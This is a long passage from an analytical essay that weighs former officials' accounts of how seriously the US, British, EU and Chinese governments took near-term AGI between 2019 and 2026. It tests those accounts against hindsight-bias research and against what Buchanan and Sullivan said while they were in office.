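Ball left on good terms in 2025, with "nothing but warm feelings" for his colleagues, but by the following summer some of them were attacking him in public. In February 2026 he had called the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk "a psychotic power grab", and in June he announced that he was joining OpenAI. Later that month he published an essay with 35 proposals for AI policy, complaining that "Nobody I know in the Trump administration has any frontier AI experience".

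In July Dean Ball predicted that the administration would eventually discourage American companies from using Chinese models by making it legally risky. David Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, meaning rules that would protect OpenAI, Ball's new employer, from competitors. Ball replied that he had not been recommending the policy. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reported that Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, called Ball the "supreme village idiot" of AI.

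The New York Post then reported that three unnamed White House officials said Ball had exaggerated his part in the Action Plan. According to a summary by SmarterX, a company that writes about AI for businesses, the officials described him as a junior-to-mid-level analyst whose ideas his colleagues regularly ignored, and one called him "at best a nuisance, and at worst irrelevant". Ball responded with jokes.

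These officials may have known exactly what Ball did, but they had a clear motive to belittle him. According to the opening of the Post's story, reproduced in Ground News' *OpenAI Strategist Dean Ball Argues Frontier AI Labs Must Counterbalance State Power*, White House officials warned that OpenAI had risked its relationship with the government by hiring him. Making him look unimportant would weaken his criticism and make him less valuable to OpenAI. Because the officials were anonymous, readers can't tell whether they had worked on the plan.

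Ball has a motive to exaggerate, because the Action Plan is his main achievement in government and was unusually well received, even among people who disliked the administration. But he described his role with some modesty before anyone challenged it. In his 2025 essay he wrote that he was not the sole author, "not by a mile", and called himself a mid-senior staffer. He told Statecraft that he had barely worked with the intelligence agencies.

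His central claim is that he "held the pen" from a blank page to the final text. When agencies sent conflicting comments, he decided between them. He sent most agencies only the parts that concerned them, and circulated the full plan within the White House about a month before publication. He also said that anything "vaguely AI-related" passed to him by default when Marco Rubio reorganized the NSC in late May 2025. Michael Kratsios, his boss at OSTP, could confirm or deny these claims.

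Other descriptions of Ball's role mostly support him. MeriTalk credited him with "a large role" when he left, long before the feud. Axios still called him an architect of the plan in July 2026. The next month, the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), which is hostile to him, called him the plan's primary drafter. But none of these accounts is first-hand, and they could all be based on what Ball or the White House told the press in 2025.

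The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because a staffer can write most of a document while more senior people make the important decisions and reject many of his ideas. On current evidence, Ball was probably the main drafter but probably had less influence over policy in general than his fame suggests.

This matters only a little for what Ball said about AGI. A junior analyst could still notice that his colleagues were divided, and Ball never claimed to know what the president or the cabinet expected. If the unnamed officials are right, the White House of 2025 looks less serious about AGI, because one of the staff members most convinced of AI's importance was easy to ignore.

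### Sacks and Krishnan

Sacks had far more influence than Ball, and his public position changed little after he left the White House in the first half of 2026. As AI czar, he had spoken of a "doomer industrial complex". In September 2026, he presented public alarm about AI as a political ploy by major players and suggested that the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). His attack on Ball in July had the same theme, that companies promote fear of AI for their own benefit.

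This consistency makes it less likely that Sacks was just repeating the White House line while he was there. But he still advises the president from outside, so changing his mind in public would hurt him. His remarks are also about other people's motives, and he could believe that companies exploit public fear whether he expected AGI in two years or 20. The remarks are good evidence that a powerful official distrusted warnings about AI, which would have made it harder for anyone in the White House to propose a plan based on those warnings.

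An account from Sriram Krishnan, the other departing AI adviser, would be a useful check on those of Sacks and Ball, because Sacks was publicly committed to one side of the argument and Ball worked mainly with people who shared his view. Krishnan could say how common each opinion was among the political staff, and whether skeptics changed their minds in private before the policy changed.

### The change in 2026

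In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. That spring the White House moved to revive government review of powerful models before release. The president signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that included an officially voluntary testing program. Ball argued in his June essay that the program was a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime", because the government now in effect decided which of the most advanced models the public could use.

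The new policy seems to have been improvised at first. According to *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (Richmond, 2026), Ball said in June that about 15 people were making up AI governance as they went along, in a panic like that of 2023. He worried that the intelligence agencies would control access to the best models, bypassing the civilian bodies that set technical standards. By then he was outside government and had a job at a frontier lab, so this is a critic's description of the process.

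Parks (2026) reported in *Trump administration misspells United States in AI memorandum* that the administration published a memorandum, signed by Trump, on an AI accord at the end of September. The Super Intelligence Force followed in October. Only two weeks before the memorandum, Sacks had been dismissing the alarm about AI as a ploy, so the president's advisers evidently did not all change their minds at the same time.

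Even if Ball described the White House of 2025 accurately, his account could have misled listeners about what it would do a year later. Someone who heard in August 2025 that the administration was divided over AI, opposed to new regulation and focused on beating China would have had little reason to expect government review of new models by the following spring. Policy on chip sales to China changed even during Ball's four months in office.

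Ball's account is evidence that the government had not been expecting superintelligence all along, even though it was setting up a Super Intelligence Force by October 2026. He spoke before Mythos existed and described many colleagues who thought AI was mostly hype. Those colleagues may have been persuaded by what Mythos could do, or they may have been overruled or replaced. Sacks and Krishnan were leaving at about the time the policy changed.

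Officials did not need to believe in AGI to change the policy, because a model that can break into computer networks is a security problem even if it can't do most other cognitive work. Public pressure also grew after Coxon resigned in September, which gave the president a political reason to act before the midterm elections.

Ball had partly anticipated this. He told Frazier and colleagues that a crisis would probably shape how the right thought about AI, though nobody could predict what kind of crisis. He later told 80,000 Hours that the American government is fundamentally reactive, and that it should usually wait until it understands a problem. If he is right, what officials believed about AGI in 2025 was a poor guide to what they would do once a model frightened them.

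## Accounts from Britain, the European Union and China

The British government took its biggest steps on AI in 2023, three years before the White House changed its policy. In June it appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to chair a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, and in November it hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Most of the people who have explained these decisions joined the government from outside as advisers. Much of their testimony dates from 2023 and early 2024, when some were still in their posts and others had only recently left.

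### Warnings in Downing Street, 2019 to 2022

Dominic Cummings was chief adviser to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, from July 2019 to November 2020. He says he wore an OpenAI T-shirt on his first day at No 10 Downing Street to make colleagues pay attention to AI. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he recalled that an interest in AI seemed "extremely eccentric" at the time. In March 2019, before he took the job, he published a blog post partly about AGI safety, *On the referendum #31*, which opened by warning that rational systems tend to protect themselves and acquire resources in dangerous ways.

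Cummings describes people who hardly thought about AGI, rather than officials who heard a warning about it and rejected it. In *Snippets 10*, a newsletter post from spring 2023, he wrote that alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, had been a niche topic five years earlier: "I never heard politicians mention it." He told the podcast that British intelligence agencies could have found out how many advanced chips China was ordering, but politicians didn't ask and the agencies wouldn't do it unprompted.

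Cummings also blamed the labs, writing that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had "mostly NOT told them what they really think". Buchanan, by contrast, remembered the labs telling the White House to get ready. If Cummings is right, many British officials had received no such warning, so they can't have dismissed it.

In January 2020 Cummings began building a data science team for the prime minister, partly to help No 10 deal with AI. He also advertised for "weirdos and misfits" to join the government. In *Opportunity to work in Downing Street and influence UK*, a discussion of the advertisement on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant considered emailing No 10 with ideas that included reducing the risks of AI arms races.

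Cummings says Johnson marginalized the data team and Liz Truss moved it out of the prime minister's office on her first day, in September 2022. In a conversation at Oxford in November 2024, which City Journal published, he said that on Keir Starmer's first day, officials gave the new prime minister a document abolishing the team. This suggests that successive governments gave technical advice a low priority, but it offers little evidence of what they thought of AGI.

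The most direct claim about warnings comes from James Phillips, a neuroscientist who joined No 10 in April 2020 as a special adviser on science and technology. In *Mind games*, an essay for The Spectator, Phillips (2023) recalled that his team often spoke to AI researchers and became increasingly concerned. He said researchers at technology companies thought they were much closer to superintelligence than the public discussion suggested, and some were frightened by their own work.

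The essay shows that a few people near the prime minister were hearing about superintelligence, but it doesn't describe what happened next. Phillips doesn't name the researchers, date the conversations or say whom his team told. He says the taskforce was holding a summit because of these dangers, but he had left government by then, and Sunak was the second prime minister since Johnson. Phillips may have learned the reasons from former colleagues, but he describes no events connecting his team's conversations to Sunak's decision.

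He gave a much longer account of his job in Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*. AGI doesn't come up. He talks mainly about COVID testing and the creation of ARIA, an agency that funds ambitious research. He is kinder to civil servants than Cummings is, and says they were happy to work with outside experts.

His COVID story still suggests how officials might have responded to an unusual warning. In April 2020 his group concluded that testing huge numbers of people quickly could matter more than using the most accurate test. Officials without the scientific training to judge the argument relied on international bodies, which advised the opposite. The policy changed only in July, after Cummings asked Phillips for a 20-page paper and called a meeting at which senior scientists agreed with it. The same officials would probably have been less receptive to a warning about superintelligence,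 because no calculation could have settled the matter and nobody was dying from it yet.

### Why the government acted in 2023

In spring 2023 Cummings expected the government to fail. He wrote that people had been briefing Whitehall, the central civil service, for months, but "They can't move." He had been out of office for more than two years, so his account was second-hand. He thought little would happen unless the prime minister made AI a top personal priority and found new money. In his view, the best hope was to appoint someone who reported to the prime minister, as the government had done for COVID vaccines.

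By June the government had done something close to this. It had found the money, brought in Hogarth and modeled the new body on the Vaccine Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. But it had talked of buying 3,000 advanced chips, well short of the roughly 100,000 Cummings wanted. He was right that a prime minister could get around the usual procedures, but he had underestimated how likely this prime minister was to do so.

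Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, led the design of the taskforce and the preparations for the summit, according to his website biography. In early 2024, after returning to his company, he explained the government's reasons in ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*. He attributed much of what happened in 2023 to Sunak's belief that "there was a limited window of time to act" and that Britain was small and nimble enough to use it. He also thought Google DeepMind's presence in Britain mattered, because politicians could talk to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

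Clifford later called the summit "the calm before the storm", with very powerful new models due in 2024. He had already used the phrase a week after the summit, while still the prime minister's representative, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), so he didn't make up this explanation later. But the "window" was a chance to agree on something before the next models arrived, and he gave no date for AGI.

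In June 2023, headlines said he had predicted that AI could kill many people within two years. He replied that the headlines didn't reflect his views, according to the IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister’s adviser warns*. In the interview behind them, he had called the short-term risks "pretty scary" and mentioned large cyberattacks and recipes for biological weapons, neither of which requires AGI.

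Hogarth's statements come from his time in the job. Two months before his appointment, he had warned in the Financial Times about a race to build "God-like AI". ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK’s new leader for AI safety?* includes his message on taking the post, which complained that AI safety was short of resources while AGI companies had raised more than $20 billion. Ministers must have known his views, so choosing him is better evidence that they took AGI seriously than the official announcement, which promised safe foundation models and "extraordinary opportunities". However, a minister can appoint someone worried about AGI as a precaution.

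Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report that the technology department had roughly 1,500 civil servants when he arrived, one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. This supports what Cummings said about the lack of expertise, and staff records could confirm it. Hogarth doesn't seem to have published a later account of why the government acted.

Sunak made the decision, but he has explained it less fully than Clifford has. *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026) quotes him saying of AI and his time as prime minister, "I wish I had done more on it". He also wished he had talked to the country more about the coming change. He said that a prime minister can push only a handful of personal priorities through the system, and that AI should be one of three. His five pledges of January 2023 concerned inflation, growth, debt, hospital waiting lists and small boats crossing the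 Channel. By that standard, AI wasn't a top priority for his government, although he took more action on it than most leaders.

The interview is mostly about jobs, and Sunak doesn't say what he expected of AGI in 2023. But in a speech a few days before the summit, he described losing control of superintelligent AI as an extreme and unlikely case that nobody needed to lose sleep over. This resembles Sullivan's position that a possibility can deserve preparation even if it isn't expected.

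Sunak got some of his information from an AI lab. The New Statesman (2026) reported that Hassabis briefed him in 2023 on the existential threat from AI. In November 2024 Hassabis addressed Starmer's cabinet, this time on how AI could bring economic growth and a more productive state.

| Witness | Position when speaking | What moved the government in 2023, on his account | Level of seriousness |
|---|---|---|---|
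| Dominic Cummings | Out of office since 2020 | Expected it not to move | Attention, by a few officials |
| James Phillips | Out of office | The speed of progress toward superintelligence | Belief, in a small team at No 10 |
| Matt Clifford | In office in 2023, then outside in early 2024 | Sunak's view that time was limited | Planning and action |
| Ian Hogarth | In office | Gave his own reason, that safety research lacked resources | Action |
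| Rishi Sunak | Out of office, in 2026 | Doesn't explain it; wishes he had done more | Action, but not priority |

### Was the civil service skeptical?

These accounts only partly support the story of a skeptical civil service moved by a few farsighted advisers. Cummings and Phillips describe officials who lacked the knowledge to judge new technical claims, rather than officials who had considered AGI and rejected it. Cummings also acknowledged in 2023 that there were "people in the deep state who understand the stakes", and that some of them wanted to act. Clifford gives most of the credit to the prime minister. He joked that he was "playing on easy mode", and agreed with his interviewer that he had worked under unusually good conditions, with political support and money.

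Civil servants did much of the work in 2023. Emran Mian, a director general in the technology department, gave evidence to MPs alongside Clifford after the summit. According to a UK Parliament transcript, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told a committee that her part of government had spent much of the summer on the summit. She praised colleagues in the technology department and the Foreign Office for doing "a terrific job". She denied that the government had stopped paying attention to other things, and said it also had to deal with short-term problems such as bias and misinformation.

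McLean's evidence doesn't contradict Cummings or Phillips, because she became chief scientific adviser only in 2023. Her predecessor, Patrick Vallance, would be a better check. He attended the meeting that changed the COVID testing policy, and could say whether anyone at No 10 passed on the warnings about superintelligence. Vallance became a Labour science minister in 2024. Officials still in the civil service are less free to reply because they are expected to stay out of political arguments, so if none of them has publicly contradicted Cummings, that does little to confirm his account.

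Officials could also have supported the summit for reasons unrelated to AGI. A diplomat, for example, might have wanted Britain to lead on a new subject. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* judged the summit a very good idea, but recorded a worry that coverage of "overhyped security fears" could turn the public against useful technology.

The same difficulty affects judgments of later governments. In February 2026 The Spectator Australia published the argument that a government that truly expected AGI would treat it as a national emergency, which critics had also said of Biden's record. In the same article, Henry de Zoete, a former No 10 adviser on AI, credited Starmer's government with "genuine strides", though those strides needn't reflect any view about AGI.

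Cummings believes the disdain lasted much longer. He wrote in *AI and power* (Cummings, 2026) in October that officials, professors and pundits had still been calling AI a fake or a scam that summer. He quotes no official by name, and says he turned his attention away from Westminster in January. In November the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that countries must urgently agree that humans should always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham's statement is good evidence of the government's position that month, but not of what civil servants thought when Cummings arrived.

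### The European Union

The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, classified AI systems by their use. It set strict rules for purposes such as hiring and policing and banned a few practices, but had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Member states and the European Parliament added those during the negotiations, and the release of ChatGPT made regulating such models urgent.

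The final version of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives extra duties to developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Its preamble mentions models that copy themselves and the difficulty of keeping AI in line with human intentions, so lawmakers had considered some of the dangers associated with AGI. But the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, a much lower standard than AGI.

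The 2021 proposal suggests that AGI wasn't a central concern for its drafters. It can't show whether they discussed AGI and left it out because it seemed remote, too hard to define or politically unhelpful. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting and has since left the Commission, is the obvious person to ask. He would need to separate his memories of 2021 from those of 2023, since the arguments after ChatGPT would reveal little about the original draft. EU staff rules also forbid former officials to disclose information from their work that isn't already public.

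### China

Clifford gives a rare account of Chinese discussions, though as an outsider. He went to Beijing before the summit and found people there more willing to talk about AI safety than the British had expected. At the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, he saw a presentation on AI systems that copy and improve themselves. The list of risks was so similar to Western ones that it reminded him of a post on an effective altruism forum.

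This shows that Chinese researchers were familiar with the dangers of very powerful AI, but not that Chinese leaders expected it soon. The researchers were talking to a British delegation that was organizing a safety summit, so they had reason to choose subjects that would interest their guests. Clifford didn't know how much of the similarity came from Chinese experts reading Western work.

He also thought China was willing to take part because it "felt very behind" in the autumn of 2023. By early 2024 Huawei's chips were improving and Chinese confidence was returning. He doubted that a summit that May could have achieved as much. If he was right, China's attendance may have had more to do with its position in the race than with a belief about AGI.

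Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has publicly argued for cooperation with the United States on the risks of AI. Her arguments show what a well-connected retired official is willing to advocate abroad, but not who disagreed with whom in Beijing or how likely anyone there thought near-term AGI was.

Former Chinese officials have strong reasons not to publish accounts of how seriously their government took near-term AGI. Retired officials usually remain members of the Communist Party, whose disciplinary rules forbid "improper" discussion of the leadership's major policies. Those who handled classified material are still bound by secrecy law after they leave their posts. China also has no changes of ruling party, which in Washington and London remove advisers from office who then want to defend their record or criticize their successors. A retired official who expected AGI by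 2030 would have as much reason to keep quiet as one who thought the idea absurd, so we can't infer from their silence that the government was unconcerned.

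## Hindsight: whether the accounts match what was said at the time

An honest former official can still misremember an old forecast because of hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes this as thinking, once we know what happened, that it was easier to foresee than it really was. The beliefs in question date mostly from 2021 to 2024, but most of the accounts come from 2025 and 2026, after AI had improved a great deal. Buchanan and Sullivan spoke publicly about AI in the last months of the Biden administration, and Buchanan had written about it before he joined, so we can compare what they remember with what they said and wrote at the time.

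### How people misremember a forecast

Suppose someone asks an adviser in late 2026 what she expected of AI in 2022. Her answer can go wrong in three steps.

1. She makes an estimate. In 2022 she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will write most of a large company's software within four years.
2. She learns the outcome. AI does write most of the software, and she uses this to make sense of earlier events. A demonstration she once thought a curiosity now looks like an early sign, and she forgets some of the evidence that pointed the other way.
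3. She rebuilds the estimate. She can't recall the number, so she starts from what she thinks now and tries to allow for what she didn't know then. She allows too little, and says 40 percent.

Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth proposed this explanation after an experiment on President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972. They described the experiment in a report, *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974), which they turned into a journal article the next year. Before the trips, they asked students at two Israeli universities to give probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing to a joint space program. After the trips, they asked the students without warning to fill in the questionnaire again with the same numbers, or, where they had forgotten a number, with the one they would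 have chosen at the time. The students then said which events they thought had happened.

Of the students whose recall erred more in one direction than the other, about three quarters remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened. The share was 67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein et al., 2016) reports that some students who had thought a meeting with Mao unlikely later recalled thinking it likely.

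Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted a line to the typical answers. For events that students thought had happened, the remembered probability was 54 plus 0.37 times the original, so an original 20 percent became about 61 percent. For events they thought had not happened, an original 20 percent stayed about the same. Unlikely events seldom happened, so the 61 percent figure comes from relatively few answers, but the gap is very wide.

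Some students had missed the first session and only said afterwards what they would have predicted. They erred in much the same way as the others, so writing down a forecast apparently does little to help a person remember it accurately. An official who gave a speech about AI in 2024 may still misremember what he thought that day, but other people can compare his account with the speech.

In a project that ran for almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts who, unlike these students, had reputations to protect. According to Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. They divided ten points among three possible outcomes of a political or economic question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts,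 according to The National Interest's *Outfoxing the Pundits*. Many experts later claimed they had given what happened a higher probability than they actually had.

The experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many small ideas, were less prone to hindsight bias than the hedgehogs, who apply one big idea everywhere. When surprised, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59 percent of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19 percent for hedgehogs. Tetlock's main finding was that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident", as he put it in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. People who remember their forecasts as better than they were are less likely to notice their overconfidence. The small group that arrived at the White House in 2021 with one strong conviction about computing power sounds more like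 hedgehogs than foxes. Their conviction has held up well, but people are most likely to exaggerate how sure they were when events have supported them.

A chapter in CIA (1999), first published as an article in 1978, applies this research to intelligence analysts. The author ran a small test on analysts who had given numerical estimates. The results weren't clear-cut, but they pointed the same way as the experiments. Suitable analysts were hard to find because the agency's estimates rarely included numbers and often left it unclear whether the event had occurred. Statements about AGI have both problems. The author expected the bias to be greater among foreign affairs professionals than among students, because the professionals' careers and self-esteem depend on their judgment. Warning people about the bias didn't eliminate it.

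The average effect across experiments is modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). In a two-group comparison, a typical person who knows the outcome would give it a higher probability than about 65 percent of the people who don't. The effect was smaller for real events than for almanac questions, and attempts to reduce it made no difference.

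*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier review of 122 studies, called the effect small. It reported a correlation of 0.17, which is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations if the groups are of equal size, so the two reviews found much the same effect. It also estimated that the bias might change the decisions of 0 to 27 percent of people, depending on the task and the information they received. We should expect former officials to exaggerate their early confidence somewhat, but a firm skeptic would rarely remember having been a believer.

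### Measuring the shift

A simple measure shows how far a memory has moved toward the outcome:

shift = (recalled estimate − original estimate) ÷ (outcome − original estimate)

The outcome counts as 100 percent if the event happened and zero if it didn't. The adviser who said 20 percent and remembers 40 has moved 20 points out of a possible 80, so her shift is 0.25. A shift of zero means she remembers correctly, and a shift of one means she remembers having been certain of the outcome. If the shift is negative, she remembers having been further from the outcome than she was.

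We don't yet know the outcome for AGI. In August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, still treated AGI as something that forecasters expected in the near to medium term. But a person's memory can also shift toward what they now believe, so we can measure the shift against their current belief instead of the outcome. If the adviser's estimates were for AGI and she now thinks it 70 percent likely, her memory has moved 20 of the 50 points between her original estimate and her current one, a shift of 0.4. Using 100 percent instead of 70 would make the error look smaller than it is.

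Neither Buchanan nor Sullivan gave a probability for AGI in the public statements discussed below, so we can't measure how much their estimates changed. We can only check whether they made a claim while in office, added it later, or stated it more firmly after leaving.

### Buchanan's record

Buchanan published his main argument about AI in the summer of 2020, when he was at Georgetown. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, in Foreign Affairs, he divided AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and argued that policymakers neglected the last. He made the same division in *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy* (Buchanan, 2020). In the Foreign Affairs article, which Majalla reprinted in full, he used GPT-3 as an example of what computing power could do and suggested export controls on chips or chipmaking equipment. This confirms an important part of what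 he told ChinaTalk more than five years later, that he believed in the importance of computing power before he joined the government and before most people were interested.

He told ChinaTalk that his view on export controls "was always maximalist", but what he wrote in the 2020 article was somewhat more cautious. He wrote that policymakers should "consider" restrictions, which "might well have diminishing marginal returns" and could help China build its own industry in the long run. He thought limiting equipment might be the most promising approach. The published record doesn't support "always", but his memory isn't necessarily wrong, since he may have become a maximalist by 2021, and academics often hedge in print.

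On December 9, 2024, with 42 days left in office, Buchanan spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The transcript, *International AI Policy* (2024), contains many of the points he later made to Klein. He said that AI was the first revolutionary technology the Defense Department had not funded, that safety standards had helped the railroads go faster, and that Biden wanted the government to keep pace with AI. He also said that the administration had "laid a foundation" and that many vital decisions were still to come. Buchanan was therefore already making this defense before Klein challenged him about how little the government had done.

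In an interview, Greg Allen mentioned AGI when he asked Buchanan about the national security memorandum. Buchanan answered that the government needed to adapt to general-purpose systems, "without getting into the AGI discussion". He then added that these systems were valuable "even if they're not general intelligence". Twelve weeks later, Buchanan told Klein that something close to AGI would quite likely arrive during Trump's term.

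Hindsight is a poor explanation for this change, because only twelve weeks had passed, AGI had not arrived, and Buchanan was making a forecast rather than remembering one. He may have held the same view in December and felt freer to express it once he had left, or he may have become more confident over the winter. His statements in office don't show which, so they neither support nor contradict his suggestion that he already saw AGI coming while in the White House.

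Allen also asked whether Buchanan had been thinking about frontier AI when the administration restricted chip sales in 2022. Buchanan said he had long been convinced of the importance of AI and computing power, but he wouldn't speak for others "because I did not have this conversation with other folks". He may have meant that he hadn't asked his colleagues before the event, or that they had never discussed it. He was more careful than he later was with Klein, when he often said "we". He also told Allen that a group including Tarun Chhabra and Chris McGuire had been thinking about computing power, which matches what he told ChinaTalk.

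Buchanan also told Allen that China's military use of the chips was indisputable, and "that's kind of all you need" to justify the controls. A year later he made a similar argument to ChinaTalk, saying the controls were good policy without any assumptions about AGI. He brought AGI into the argument only in the later interview, after the interviewer had raised it.

Some of his later remarks are openly hindsight. He told ChinaTalk that the administration should have restricted high-bandwidth memory earlier, but he doesn't claim to have foreseen how important it would become. In December 2024 he had explained that this component was only starting to matter in 2022 and had since become much more important. He also said he would have wanted to act faster "especially given what I now know" about how correct the theory was. Because he distinguishes what he knows now from what he knew then, he is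 less likely to be confusing the two.

### Why computing power doesn't give a date

The 2020 article does not prove that Buchanan expected AGI soon, even though he was right about computing power and many people now think computing power will lead to AGI. Predicting a date also requires knowing how much computing power AGI needs and how fast the supply will grow, and assuming that no other ingredient is missing.

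Buchanan quoted an OpenAI estimate that the computing power used to train the top AI projects grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. That is a doubling about every four months. If growth continued at that rate and AGI needed 1,000 times as much computing power as GPT-3, reaching that level would take about ten doublings, and AGI would have arrived in late 2023. If AGI needed a billion times as much, it would take about 30 doublings and arrive in 2030. If AGI needed 1,000 times as much but computing power doubled only every 24 months, the pace Buchanan gave for individual chips, it would arrive in 2040.

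All three dates are compatible with the article, because Buchanan didn't mention AGI or say how much computing power it would need. He did write that policymakers had a window to act and that it was probably closing. That passage is about how long China would depend on foreign chips and equipment, though a reader in 2026 might take it as a warning about AGI.

Someone who expected AGI by 2028 might well have written this article in 2020, but so might someone who only wanted to keep good chips out of Chinese weapons.

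### Sullivan's record

Sullivan's most useful statement from his time in office is the speech he gave at the National Defense University on October 24, 2024, to introduce the national security memorandum. He said in it that the uncertainty in AI development was "unprecedented". He had spent four years asking laboratory heads, scientists and civil society advocates what to expect, and their answers ranged widely. At one extreme, experts thought AI would improve exponentially and build on itself, perhaps "well within this decade". At the other, they thought progress had stopped, soon would, or would at least slow considerably, so applying existing systems was what mattered.

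He said it was his job to make sure the government was ready for every scenario in this range, in "2025, 2027, 2030, and beyond". Ten months later he told The Cognitive Revolution that powerful AI might arrive within a couple of years, but that he wasn't certain it would come by 2027, 2028 or 2030. The two statements are very close, even in the years he chose, so he already had his "planning assumption" before he left. The eight possible worlds he described in 2026 develop the same idea. He also called the speed of change "breathtaking" almost three months before he used the word at the White House briefing.

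Sullivan didn't use the term AGI in the speech or say how likely he thought either end of the range was. He later complained that people making AI strategy fail to work out how confident they are that AGI is close, and judging by this speech, his own office had failed to do so too.

He also didn't mention the exercise that TIME says he started in 2022 to prepare for AGI. The "extended conversations in the Situation Room" he referred to from the previous year were about how AI chips and computing power should spread around the world. The exercise was classified, so its absence from a public speech doesn't prove that it didn't happen. The speech supports the general claim that he wanted the government to plan for very rapid progress, but it doesn't help confirm the 2022 date.

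Sullivan made his strongest later claim to The Wire China in early 2026, when he said that even before ChatGPT "we had conviction that AI was going to transform basically everything". In October 2024 he had called AI "potentially transformative" and discussed at length the possibility that progress would slow. The two statements are compatible, because he noted that even the experts who expected a plateau thought AI would be consequential. But in 2026 he recalled being surer in 2022 than he sounded in 2024, when he had two more years of evidence. This is the kind of change hindsight bias would produce.

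Sullivan may have been more certain in private than he sounded in the speech. He was presenting a new policy to military officers less than two weeks before an election, and officials had reasons to avoid the term AGI. The table compares what the two men said before leaving office with what they said later.

| Subject | Before leaving office | Later account | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan on computing power | Central to his 2020 article and his CSIS talk | His early hypotheses have come true | Already said |
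| Buchanan on justifying the chip controls | China's military use of chips was enough | The controls don't need assumptions about AGI | Already said, without mentioning AGI |
| Buchanan on how strict to be | Consider controls, with doubts about their long-term effect (2020) | He was "always maximalist" | Firmer |
| Buchanan on AGI | Declined to discuss it | Something close to it is quite likely by January 2029 | New |
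| Sullivan on timing | Experts disagree, so prepare for the whole range | Powerful AI is a "distinct possibility" within a few years | Already said, in more general terms |
| Sullivan on the need to adopt AI | The best team could lose if it never took the field | The security agencies were "behind the curve" | Already said, less bluntly |
| Sullivan on planning for AGI | Not mentioned in the speech | Planning meetings began in 2022 | New |
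| Sullivan on views before ChatGPT | AI is "potentially transformative", with great uncertainty | "We had conviction" that it would transform basically everything | Firmer |

### What everyone knows by late 2026

Anyone who looks back now knows how far AI has come. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest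 simulated company network, which had no active defenders, in every completed run. But progress has been uneven. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and more open-ended ones.

This makes the date of an account important. Buchanan spoke to Klein in March 2025 and Sullivan spoke to The Cognitive Revolution that August, before any of these results. Sunak said in 2026 that he wished he had done more about AI as prime minister, but he doesn't claim to have known what was coming.

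McGuire's account was also given after the fact, but he remembers being less sure than some of his colleagues that the scaling laws would hold. Hindsight bias would tend to make him remember being more confident, so this is one of the more reliable descriptions of what the team believed.

Interviewers could get more answers like McGuire's by asking a question that the CIA chapter recommends to analysts: "If the opposite outcome had occurred, would I have been surprised?" They could ask a former official to imagine that AI progress had stopped in 2023. An official who would have been astonished probably did expect rapid progress, while one who can easily picture explaining the halt to colleagues was probably less sure than they now remember.

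Audiences are subject to the same bias. In an experiment described in the CIA chapter, people read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and estimated the chances of four possible results. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average. Those told that the British had won gave that result 57 percent, though they were supposed to judge only from the account. Across six such tests, being told that something had happened roughly doubled its apparent probability. People who now ask how the Biden White House could have failed to plan for mass job losses or AI hackers may therefore overestimate how obvious these dangers were in 2022. The criticism is fairer for late 2024, when Sullivan was telling officers to prepare for very rapid progress.

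### Skeptics who remember having doubts

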